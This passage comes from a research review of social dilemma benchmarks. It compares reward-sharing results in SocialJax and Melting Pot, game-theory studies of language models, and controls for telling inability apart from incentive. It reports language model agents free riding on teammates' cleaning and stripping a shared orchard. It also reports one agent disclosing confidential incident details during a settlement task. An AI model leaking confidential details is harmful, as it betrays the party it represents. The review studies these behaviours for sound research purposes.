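A ratio of 0 is ordinary individual reward, and a ratio of 1 is equivalent to a common reward. In Clean Up, with seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 means each agent keeps 25 percent of its own reward and gets 12.5 percent of every other agent's.

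These are the mean returns for five of the environments, with standard deviations:

| Environment | Individual reward | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1,260 ± 87 | 1,780 ± 340 | 1,310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
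| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |

Some reward sharing helped in every environment. A little was enough in Coop Mining, but in Gift Refinement anything less than a common reward reduced the agents' return by at least a third. Harvest: Open needed more sharing than Harvest: Closed, where walls already protect some of the apples.

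Surprisingly, in Clean Up, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward ended up with barely half the total of agents that partly favoured themselves. The researchers attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which action earned a reward. Suppose each of an agent's six co-players has a 50 percent chance of eating an apple at a given step. Their combined reward then varies from step to step with a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is more than the 1 point the agent adds by eating an apple itself, so the effect of its own action is hard to pick out under a common reward. At a ratio of 0.5, the agent's own apple counts twice as much as anyone else's, and its contribution stands out twice as clearly. Cleaning is harder to credit than eating because its benefit arrives later and mostly through apples that others eat.

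A common reward can also produce lazy agents. If two agents already keep the river clean, a third gets the same reward whether or not it works, so it may never learn to do anything useful. Unlike a free rider, which gains by letting others work, a lazy agent would gain by helping more because it shares in the total reward, but it hasn't learned how. Leibo and colleagues suspected this problem in one of Melting Pot's chemistry games, where agents have to keep two cycles of reactions going. OPRE agents averaged 237.9 there when trained on their own rewards and 5.1 with a common reward.

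The *SocialJax* experiment is consistent with the credit assignment explanation but doesn't test it separately. The certainty of the Clean Up result also depends on the number of training runs, which the paper doesn't state. With three runs, the 95 percent intervals would be 1,780 ± 844 and 970 ± 223, which overlap. With ten, they would be 1,780 ± 243 and 970 ± 64, and the difference would be clear.

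The same uncertainty affects the claim that Harvest: Open *requires* a common reward. The researchers looked for the smallest ratio that achieved at least 95 percent of the best return. A ratio of 0.75 achieved 94 percent, which is below the threshold by less than the variation between runs.

### Social value orientation

For agents with social value orientation, which Demir and colleagues also tested, *SocialJax* expresses the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own as an angle,

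θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and gives agent i the adjusted reward

U_i = r_i − w × |target angle − θ|,

where w sets how much a departure from the target costs. When an agent has exactly as much as the others' average, θ is 45°. When it has three times as much, θ is about 18°. At 0° the agent has everything and the others nothing, and at 90° the reverse.

| Target angle | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
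|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.02 | 0.06 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Harvest: Open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Coop Mining | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |

The researchers' summary that returns rise with the angle and are lowest at 0° is broadly right, but in all three Harvest games returns fell slightly up to 45° before rising. Aiming for equality did not help preserve the orchard, presumably because agents that strip it together also end up equal.

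The researchers call the 0° setting "individualistic", which is misleading because an agent with a target of 0° loses reward whenever the others have any, and so has a reason to keep their rewards low. Ordinary selfish learners have no such reason, and they earned 232 in Mushrooms and 446 in Coop Mining, far more than the 0° agents' 6 and 210. The researchers also chose w using a target of 90° and kept it for every other angle, which may favour the more altruistic targets.

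### Apples that nobody ate

The behaviour counts are meant to show what returns leave out. In Harvest, the count of remaining apples separates selfish agents, which left one or two, from all the others. But the count is highest when agents don't eat at all, so agents that earned nothing would get the best possible score.

In the three Harvest games, altruistic agents, which had a 90° target, left between 23 and 38 apples on the map, compared with 18 to 24 for common-reward agents. The altruistic agents were more cooperative by this measure, but their returns were lower, at 234 to 310 compared with 338 to 420. The researchers acknowledge the problem and explain that altruistic agents may leave apples for others, which wastes part of the harvest when the others leave them too.

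Reading the count together with the return solves most of this problem. Few remaining apples and a low return suggest a stripped orchard, while many remaining apples and a low return suggest that agents aren't picking enough. Other counts can mislead in different ways. In Mushrooms, an agent that eats only green mushrooms, which reward everyone equally, gets a cooperation count of zero.

### What the suites report and omit

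| | Melting Pot (2021) | SocialJax |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | Average return of the agents under test | Returns and one behaviour count per environment |
| Division of returns | Equality among background players only | Not reported |
| Unfamiliar partners | Yes | No |
| Check that each game is a dilemma | Rough labels | Schelling diagrams |
| Training runs per result | One | Not stated |
| Computing cost | Over 1,000 processors, according to *SocialJax* | Hours on one graphics processor |

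SocialJax is fast, but it does not test agents with strangers. This gap matters because, in its main training curves for independent learners, all agents share a single neural network, so each agent trains with copies of itself. In Melting Pot, agents' returns fall when they play with strangers, so such a training score may reveal little about how agents would perform with unfamiliar partners.

Newer suites have extended the range of games. OpenSocialJax (2026) adapts several of these environments for language model agents. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (May 2026) is a platform for learning agents whose relationships mix cooperation with competition.

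Reporting how agents divide their returns would take almost no extra work in Melting Pot or SocialJax, since both already give every agent its own reward at each step. Testing agents alongside others they haven't trained with takes more work, because researchers must first train those other agents and check that they behave as intended.

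## How do language model agents fare in social dilemmas?

An agent in Melting Pot can train in a game for a billion steps before its test. A language model instead reads the rules in a prompt of a few pages and replies with a move. Its weights do not change during the game, so it can adapt to its partners only through the record of earlier play that the experimenter adds to the prompt.

In reinforcement learning, points change an agent's policy, but for a language model they are numbers in a text. Their influence depends on the model's training and instructions, so an experimenter who tells a model to maximise its own points partly determines the result. The model's training data may also include the prisoner's dilemma and its standard analysis. In the studies below, models choose every move themselves, whereas Gallego's models wrote programs.

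### Payoff tables in a prompt

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 ten-round games with one another. A model's score was its points as a share of the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. The models scored well in prisoner's dilemma-type games, but a full score in those games requires exploiting a cooperator in every round.

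When a partner defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the rest, GPT-4 never cooperated again. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and assuming that GPT-4 cooperates in the first round, it earns 36 points and its partner earns 4. If GPT-4 forgave the partner and cooperated from the second round on, it would earn 27 and the partner 31. This would raise the pair's total from 40 to 58 but lower GPT-4's own score from 90 percent to 68 percent of the 40-point maximum.

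Whether GPT-4 played badly depends on its goal. The number of rounds was known, so defecting in every round is the equilibrium. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect only once, it defected in every round, which is the best reply. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round.

The models did worse at coordination. In the "battle of the sexes", two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which is better. GPT-4 failed to match a partner that alternated between the options, though it improved when asked to predict the partner's move first. Later models varied widely in this game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated games, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

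Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen3-30B. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0;
- a public goods game for three players;
- a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5, both receive the lower price, and a player who named a lower price than the other takes $2 from the other;
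- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds.

Each game also had versions that gave selfish players a reason to cooperate. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
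|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repeated, same partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Repeated, new partners with visible records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| A mediator plays for those who delegate to it | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Binding contracts on payments | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

In single-round games, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it defected about 80 percent of the time. This defection is weak evidence of a selfish disposition, because a player who wants only its own points should defect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

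In the repeated games, another round followed each one with a probability of 0.8. By the grim trigger calculation used earlier, cooperation can be an equilibrium when this probability is at least 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma and about 0.63 in the trust game. The models therefore had a selfish reason to cooperate in all four games. The strength of this incentive doesn't explain the differences between games, because the models cooperated most in the trust game, which has the highest threshold, and achieved only about a third of the possible gain in the traveler's dilemma, which has the lowest.

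Visible records helped less than one might expect. The models defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners with no record yet.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which even a selfish player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates. The models averaged 3.67 points in single rounds and 4.79 in repeated play, out of an apparent maximum of 5. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o had the lowest averages in single rounds, so some of the failure to cooperate comes from trouble coordinating rather than the temptation to defect.

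### Do models trained to reason cooperate less?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a public goods game, played by seven copies of a model for 15 rounds. Agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the receiver one. A punishment cost the punisher one token and took three from the target. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

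In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Trained to reason | Average contribution | Free riding | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | no | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
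| o3-mini, low effort | yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, which fits poorly with the claim that reasoning itself undermines cooperation. The high-effort figure and the o1-preview figure each come from a single run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and none had a counterpart that differed only in its reasoning training, so other differences between the models could explain the gap.

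Tewolde and colleagues offer a closer comparison, since they tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Averaged over the four repeated games, it scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without, a difference well within the margin of error. They suggest that models that answer without reasoning may still have trained on other models' reasoning, which would blur the distinction. The 2025 result still holds for a few older models, but it does not establish that reasoning makes models selfish.

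Contributions also don't show how well a group did. Llama contributed the most, but GPT-4o earned more. Without punishments, the average payoff in this game is 40 + 0.6 × the average contribution, because each token in the pool returns 1.6 tokens to the group. GPT-4o almost never punished and earned 48.1, close to the formula's 48.2. High-effort o3-mini would have earned 47.5 without punishments but earned 37.0, less than the 40 that seven complete free riders would each get. Each punishment destroys four tokens, so punishments probably account for most of the loss, much as fines did among the envious agents in Harvest.

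People in the experiment that inspired this one gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas all the language models gave more rewards than punishments. A reward just moves a token from one agent to another, so it can help the group only by changing later behaviour.

### GovSim and the shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models can hold back from exhausting a shared resource, which games about contributing to a pool do not test. Five copies of a model decide each month how much to harvest, and the resource lasts only if they leave enough for it to recover. Only the largest models ever kept the resource from collapsing, and the best had a survival rate below 54 percent. Communication between the agents was key to success.

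The collapses may occur because models fail to foresee the long-term effect of their harvests. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a remedy called universalization, in which the prompt states that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount.

The 54 percent figure is for models from early 2024 and is weak evidence about current ones. Researchers still build on the simulation, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), but evidence on the latest models comes from a different commons, the orchard in OpenSocialJax.

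### OpenSocialJax and its hidden rules

Guo and colleagues tested eight models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and five open models. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. Each episode had five trials of up to 400 steps, and the map and hidden rules stayed the same across trials. Every model played three episodes of each game, one per random seed, and all models faced the same three sets of conditions.

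In OpenCleanup, agents must discover how to make cleaning tools. An agent picks up two base tools in order from four kinds, which gives 16 possible pairs. Seven pairs work, and each has a different effect. Five each clear light waste of one colour, one lightens dark waste, and one lightens medium waste. There are 16!/9! = 57,657,600 ways to assign these effects to the pairs.

In OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness. For each colour, hidden rules rank the stages by reward and by how fast the apple grows back after picking. Three stages can be ranked in 3! = 6 ways, so the ten rankings give 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible rule sets.

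The agents could not talk or see one another's scores. At each step, an agent received a text map of its surroundings, a record of the rules it had discovered and its own notes. After each trial, it condensed its notes into a short list for the next one.

In OpenCleanup, agents quickly benefited from knowing the rules. Most models spent between a fifth and a third of their steps exploring in the first trial, and less than 5 percent in later trials. Claude's teams ate their first apple around step 157 in the first trial and around step 47 in later ones, while GPT-6 Sol's teams improved from step 145 to step 74. Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, but the earnings of several then fell.

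The decline was partly due to how unevenly the agents shared the cleaning. Guo and colleagues measured this with the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σ s_i², where s_i is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. The number is 5 when five agents clean equally, and 2.5 when one agent does 60 percent of the cleaning and the other four do 10 percent each. It fell over the trials for nearly every model.

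Fewer cleaners can mean free riding or a sensible division of labour, so Guo and colleagues also looked at total cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning almost as much as before and maintained their returns. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned and earned less in later trials, which suggests free riding.

The agents' notes suggest how it developed. After the second trial, one GPT-6 Luna agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. A teammate had cleared 49 cells and eaten none. Since each agent sees only its own apples, harvesting looks like the cause of success even when someone else's cleaning made the apples grow. Independent reinforcement learners face the same problem, but these agents learn through written lessons while the model's weights stay fixed.

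### The orchard

No team kept the orchard in OpenHarvest alive for a full trial, even though Guo and colleagues told every agent that a patch eaten bare would produce nothing for the rest of the trial. Most models' teams stripped the orchard early in all five trials. Claude's teams made it last much longer and did best in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of Claude's agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile because others would take the apples.

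| Model | Hidden payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per apple | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |
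| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

DeepSeek's agents knew as many of the payoffs as Claude's but earned a third less. Dividing return by points per apple shows that Claude's agents ate about 16 apples each, compared with about 14 for every other model. Most of Claude's lead therefore came from eating apples at the right stage, and a smaller part from eating more of them. Good timing takes some restraint, since an agent that waits for an apple to reach its best stage risks losing it to a rival. Still, Claude's higher return overstates how much better its teams conserved the orchard.

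### Mixed teams

Guo and colleagues then formed a team of five agents, each running a different model: Claude, GPT-6 Sol and three of the open models (GLM, DeepSeek and the larger Qwen).

In OpenCleanup, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Guo and colleagues conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain the public good. This slightly overstates the result because, according to Claude's notes from one episode, three teammates lightened waste and only one never cleaned.

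It is also unclear whether Claude was being generous. In this game's Schelling diagram, a lone cooperator did better than it would have if everyone defected, so an agent that cares only about its own apples may still clean if it expects the others to stop cleaning.

In OpenHarvest, Claude's advantage disappeared. The mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the weaker models had on their own, and Claude's return fell to their level. Claude wrote in one note, "Apples held back mostly go to others." This fits the game's Schelling diagram, which showed both greed and fear. An agent that spares an apple in OpenHarvest leaves it for whoever arrives next, whereas a cleaner in OpenCleanup can collect some of the apples it creates.

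### Wording, memory, luck and goals

All these results depend on prompts, and a small change of wording might change a model's behaviour. Akata and colleagues checked this by changing the order and labels of the options and the units of payoff, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the parameters of their game and tried a narrative version of the prompt. The main patterns largely held, but they ran these checks only on Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini. The sentence about mistakes did make GPT-4 forgiving, but it gave the model new information about its partner, which might change a reasonable player's behaviour too.

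It is hard to rule out that models have memorised the games. Akata and colleagues and Tewolde and colleagues used neutral labels for the actions, but a model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its four payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told their agents that they were in a public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues report that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that it is over-represented in training data. Their payoffs support this suspicion only weakly, because models scored higher in the trust game in both kinds of repeated play. Familiarity could raise or lower cooperation, since textbooks recommend defection in a single round and often praise tit-for-tat in repeated games.

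The hidden rules of OpenSocialJax are a better safeguard, because no model can have memorised which of 57 million rule sets it will face. A model may still recognise the dilemma, since the prompt for OpenCleanup calls the game "Clean Up", a name researchers have used for years.

Small samples limit what the studies can show about particular models. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination three times and rely on totals over more than 50,000 decisions, which works well for comparing versions of a game but less well for ranking models within one. Guo and colleagues also used three seeds, and their charts show bands of one standard deviation. A 95 percent interval for three seeds would be about 2.5 times as wide as those bands. All models faced the same three sets of conditions, which makes the comparison fairer, but three maps are few when the rules vary so much. Their safest finding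 is that the teams exhausted the orchard, because every team did so.

The most serious objection is that a model that defects may simply be following instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points, and Guo and colleagues told each agent that only the apples it ate itself would count for it. GPT-4o contributed more than two thirds of its tokens when the prompt set no goal, but defected about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game when told to maximise its points. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two games also differ in other ways, including length and the possibility of punishment.

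Telling models to be selfish makes sense for testing whether a mechanism such as a contract works on selfish players. To learn how a model behaves by default, researchers would need to run the same game with selfish, neutral and group-minded instructions. Guo and colleagues came close with the role prompts behind their Schelling diagrams, but they tested only one model and had no neutral prompt.

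## When do social dilemmas add to performance-only benchmarks?

A performance-only benchmark ranks agents by one score, such as return, win rate or tasks solved. One score is enough when readers can judge a result without weighing one agent's gain against another's loss, as in single-agent tasks, team games with a shared reward and two-player zero-sum games.

### Where one score is enough

MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and a language model's score is the share it solves. No other agent is involved, and the same is true for a lone agent in a commons, like the one in Perolat and colleagues' small orchard.

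*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies a team task in which ten copies of a language model do jobs that each require four pieces of information. The agents start with different pieces and can ask each other for what they lack. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, because it keeps its own copy. All the agents are prompted to maximise the group's total revenue, so the number of finished jobs is a fair score.

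The score also has a ceiling of about 200 tasks, because each of the ten agents always has two tasks open and takes two rounds to finish them, one to request pieces and one to submit, which allows 10 × 2 × 10 tasks in 20 rounds. A script that always requests pieces, sends pieces and submits tasks finished 204. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 161.

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, the standard is the value of the game, v. This is the average payoff that one player can guarantee itself and that the other can hold it to. An agent's exploitability is how far it falls below v against the opponent that does best against it:

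exploitability of policy x = v − min over y of u(x, y),

where u(x, y) is the agent's average payoff when it plays x and its opponent plays y. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. An agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses 0.25 per round to an opponent that always plays paper. Its exploitability is therefore 0.25.

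Win rate is less reliable than exploitability. Always playing paper beats this agent but has an exploitability of 1, because scissors beats it every time. In a game as large as chess, nobody can calculate the best reply to a policy, so developers use match results instead.

General-sum games have no such standard. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoffs, and a player's policy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with an opponent's policy from another. Neither is true of social dilemmas. The stag hunt has one equilibrium that gives each player 4 and another that gives each player 1. In chicken, each of two agents may have learned the equilibrium in which it gets 4 and its partner gives way. If these two agents play each other, both defect and get 0.

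Maximizing the guaranteed payoff is a poor aim in a social dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects is guaranteed at least 1 per round, and no policy can guarantee more. This agent is optimal by the standard used for zero-sum games, but two such agents produce the lowest total payoff in the game.

A social dilemma is worth adding when a system will deal with agents whose rewards differ from its own. For example, measuring capability alone is not enough if a company's purchasing agent will negotiate with other firms' agents. A company that uses a model only to solve equations would learn little from testing it in Harvest.

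### Inability or incentive?

A group can fail in a dilemma because its agents lack the skill to cooperate or because their incentives favour defection. Both lower the collective return, but they call for different remedies. If the task is to clean a river, agents that can't aim at the waste may need more training or a larger network, while agents that can clean but gain by leaving it to others need different incentives. A larger network may make the latter defect more, as it did for agents in Gathering.

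Four controls help to separate the two causes:

1. **One agent alone.** Put a single agent in the environment, on a map it can manage. If it does well, it can find its way around and learn the delayed effects of its actions, although this doesn't test coordination. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent passed, but on a smaller map than the group's. In *SocialJax*'s version of Clean Up, apples need at least three cleaners, so the researcher would also have to slow the pollution.
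2. **Common reward.** Train the group on its total reward. If it now succeeds, its agents are able to cooperate, and their separate incentives probably caused the original failure. If it still fails, the cause remains unclear, because agents may not be able to tell whose action earned the reward. Partial sharing is worth trying too, since it beat a common reward in Clean Up.
3. **The same environment without the dilemma.** Keep the map and the actions, but reward the helpful act directly. In Cleanup, for instance, pay agents for clearing waste and count only the apples when comparing results. If the river still fills with waste, temptation is not the explanation.
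4. **Fixed partners.** Place one trained agent among partners that always cooperate, and then among partners that always defect. An agent that can contribute but leaves the work to cooperators is free riding. Its return among defectors shows whether it can protect itself.

Yadav and colleagues combined the last two controls. Their task has no dilemma, because an agent gains nothing by withholding information. In one condition, software requested every missing piece of information from every agent that held it, and the models decided only whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the models only had to ask and submit. The table shows the number of tasks finished as a percentage of the 204 that the script finished.

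| Model | Normal play | Requests automated (tests sending) | Replies automated (tests asking and submitting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had fairly similar scores in normal play, but for opposite reasons. Flash sent information readily but was poor at asking and submitting, while GPT-5-mini did both well but often failed to send. Explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of models that lacked competence, and a small bonus for sending helped those that withheld information.

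o3-mini fits this account less well. In normal play, it sent about 95 truthful pieces for every 100 requests, a figure that includes pieces nobody had asked for. Yet its output fell by two thirds when software made the requests. Reluctance to share would not explain why more requests led to fewer finished tasks. The software may have sent more requests than the model could handle, which would be an inability. Even a careful control can mix the two causes.

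*CooperBench* (2026) attributes the failures of coding agents mainly to inability. The agents told each other their plans but did not keep their commitments or anticipate their partners' actions, so communication alone did not improve coordination.

Yadav and colleagues also compared finished tasks with general ability, as measured by users' votes in Chatbot Arena, and found a correlation of only 0.16. If this held for models in general, no performance benchmark could replace a test of cooperation. But with only eight models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

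### Equal totals, different diagnoses

The results below are invented. Two systems each supply five agents for a version of Cleanup in which a scripted team gathers 1,000 apples per episode. Each total is an average over ten training runs, with a 95 percent interval of about ±30.

| Invented result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Own rewards: total apples | 400 | 400 |
| Individual returns in one run | 170, 150, 60, 10, 10 | 84, 82, 80, 78, 76 |
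| Equality in that run | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| One agent alone, small map: share of best possible harvest | 95% | 35% |
| Common reward: total apples | 900 | 420 |
| Agents paid for cleaning: total apples | 880 | 410 |
| One agent, four scripted cooperators: cleaning shots that hit waste | 2 of 2 | 9 of 70 |
| One agent, four scripted free riders: cleaning shots that hit waste | 1 of 1 | 8 of 72 |

A benchmark that reported only collective return would give the systems the same score. System A's agents can clean and do so when a common reward or a payment makes it worthwhile, but when each agent receives only its own reward, they leave the cleaning to others. System B's agents keep trying to clean but usually miss, and changing their incentives doesn't help much.

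System B's low total under a common reward would not be enough to show that its agents lack ability, since they might be unable to tell which actions increased the reward. The results from the tests with a lone agent and those where agents are rewarded for cleaning make the diagnosis more reliable, because in both tests an agent's own reward reflects its own cleaning.

High equality is a poor reason to prefer System B. Its agents try to clean even among free riders, so selfish partners could exploit them if training improved their aim. The agents might also learn to free ride once they were skilled enough to profit from it. Perolat and colleagues' agents likewise spared the orchard early in training only because they were clumsy.

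### What a report should contain

A benchmark needs to score conduct separately, even when agents succeed at the task. In one test in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), two agents settled a dispute over a breached service agreement. Both filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential details about responsibility for the incident.

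A report on a social dilemma should therefore contain at least:

- **A capability score.** This can come from the lone agent, from the game without the dilemma or from a separate measure of knowledge. Guo and colleagues recorded which hidden rules each agent had discovered, and so could show that knowing the rules did not sustain cooperation. Simple scripts provide reference points. In OpenHarvest, only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol clearly beat a script that ate apples as fast as possible.
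- **Individual returns.** With every agent's return, readers can apply a different welfare function from the researcher's.
- **Social metrics, next to the return.** In OpenCleanup, GPT-6 Sol's teams shared their returns as evenly as Claude's but earned much less, so equality alone would have made them look equally good.
- **Partner types.** The report should say whether the agents trained and played with copies of themselves, unfamiliar agents, fixed cooperators, fixed defectors or people.
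- **Uncertainty.** Readers need the number of independent training runs, or of seeds for a language model, and preferably the result of each one.

For language models, the report also needs the exact goal in the prompt.

### The case against relying on dilemmas

The controls take a lot of computing time. Ten training runs each for the normal game, the lone agent, the common reward and the game without the dilemma make 40 runs. Even for a simple game like Coins, these runs take up to 120 hours in SocialJax and would take about eight months in Melting Pot.

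A more basic objection is that results depend on details the designer chose. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave 14 language models realistic scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. When payoffs were stated explicitly, the models made equilibrium choices 7.7 percentage points more often and choices with the highest total payoff 10.6 points less often. Real situations rarely come with a payoff table, so matrix games may make models look more selfish than they would be in use.

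People are also sensitive to such details. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites evidence that people behave less generously when the game also lets them take money from the other player. It also notes legitimate doubts about how well economic games reflect real behaviour. *Framing the Game* (2025) argues that narrow game set-ups limit what a test can reveal, and uses a wide range of short scenarios modelled on situations a deployed model could face.

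Artificial worlds remain useful for finding causes because a researcher can change one payoff and keep everything else the same. The objection applies much more strongly to using a score as a forecast.

### Do game results predict teamwork?

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) test such forecasts most directly, in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open models play six economic games, then used the same models as teams of agents that analysed synthetic data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Another language model graded the reports from 0 to 1.

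The table shows how much the grades changed, on average, when a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher. The estimates control for model size and three ability benchmarks, including MATH-500. The sixth game had only small effects.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort where the lowest effort sets the payoff | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
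| More taken from a commons | −0.07 | +0.65 | no clear effect |
| More taken from a commons with punishment | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| More withdrawn in a team production game | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| More given to the group in a public goods game | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |

Behaviour in the games predicted the grades, but more cooperative models were not always better teammates. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The two commons games had large, opposite effects on quality, which can happen when two predictors are too closely related for a regression to separate them reliably. For a model that takes one standard deviation more in both games, the effects nearly cancel, leaving a net effect of +0.13.

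The production game has the most consistent results, but its measure is hard to interpret. Ten players, split into two groups of five, each withdraw up to 10 tokens from a pool of 200. A group's output is 1,000 multiplied by the fraction of the pool that remains and by the product of its members' withdrawals, with each withdrawal first divided by 10. If both groups produce at least 50, every player receives 20 tokens. Either way, players lose the tokens they withdrew.

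If everyone withdraws 5, each group produces 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ = 23, and every player loses 5. If everyone withdraws 6, each group produces 54, and every player gains 14. If everyone withdraws 10, each player's gain falls to 10. Withdrawing more therefore helps the group up to a point and then hurts it, so low withdrawals can mean either restraint or a failure to contribute.

The paper's intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The analysis uses 3,473 results, about 85 per model, but the game scores differ only between the 41 models. The regression has no term for other lasting differences between models, so it treats results from the same model as more independent than they are.

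Kumar and colleagues claim only an association, but one part of their study comes closer to testing cause and effect because they varied the prompt for the same models. Asking agents to reason about what others were thinking made them more cooperative in the games. In the science tasks, the same request made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

The games also save less time than the paper's claimed 67-fold speed-up implies. One pass through all six takes 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 for one science run, but a reliable profile needs about 20 passes, which take roughly as long as three science runs. Because the science tasks are themselves simulations, the study does not show whether game scores predict how deployed agents behave. To find out, researchers would have to record the scores before deployment, follow the agents in use, and check whether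 the scores improve on forecasts from ability benchmarks alone.

### Do agents behave like people?

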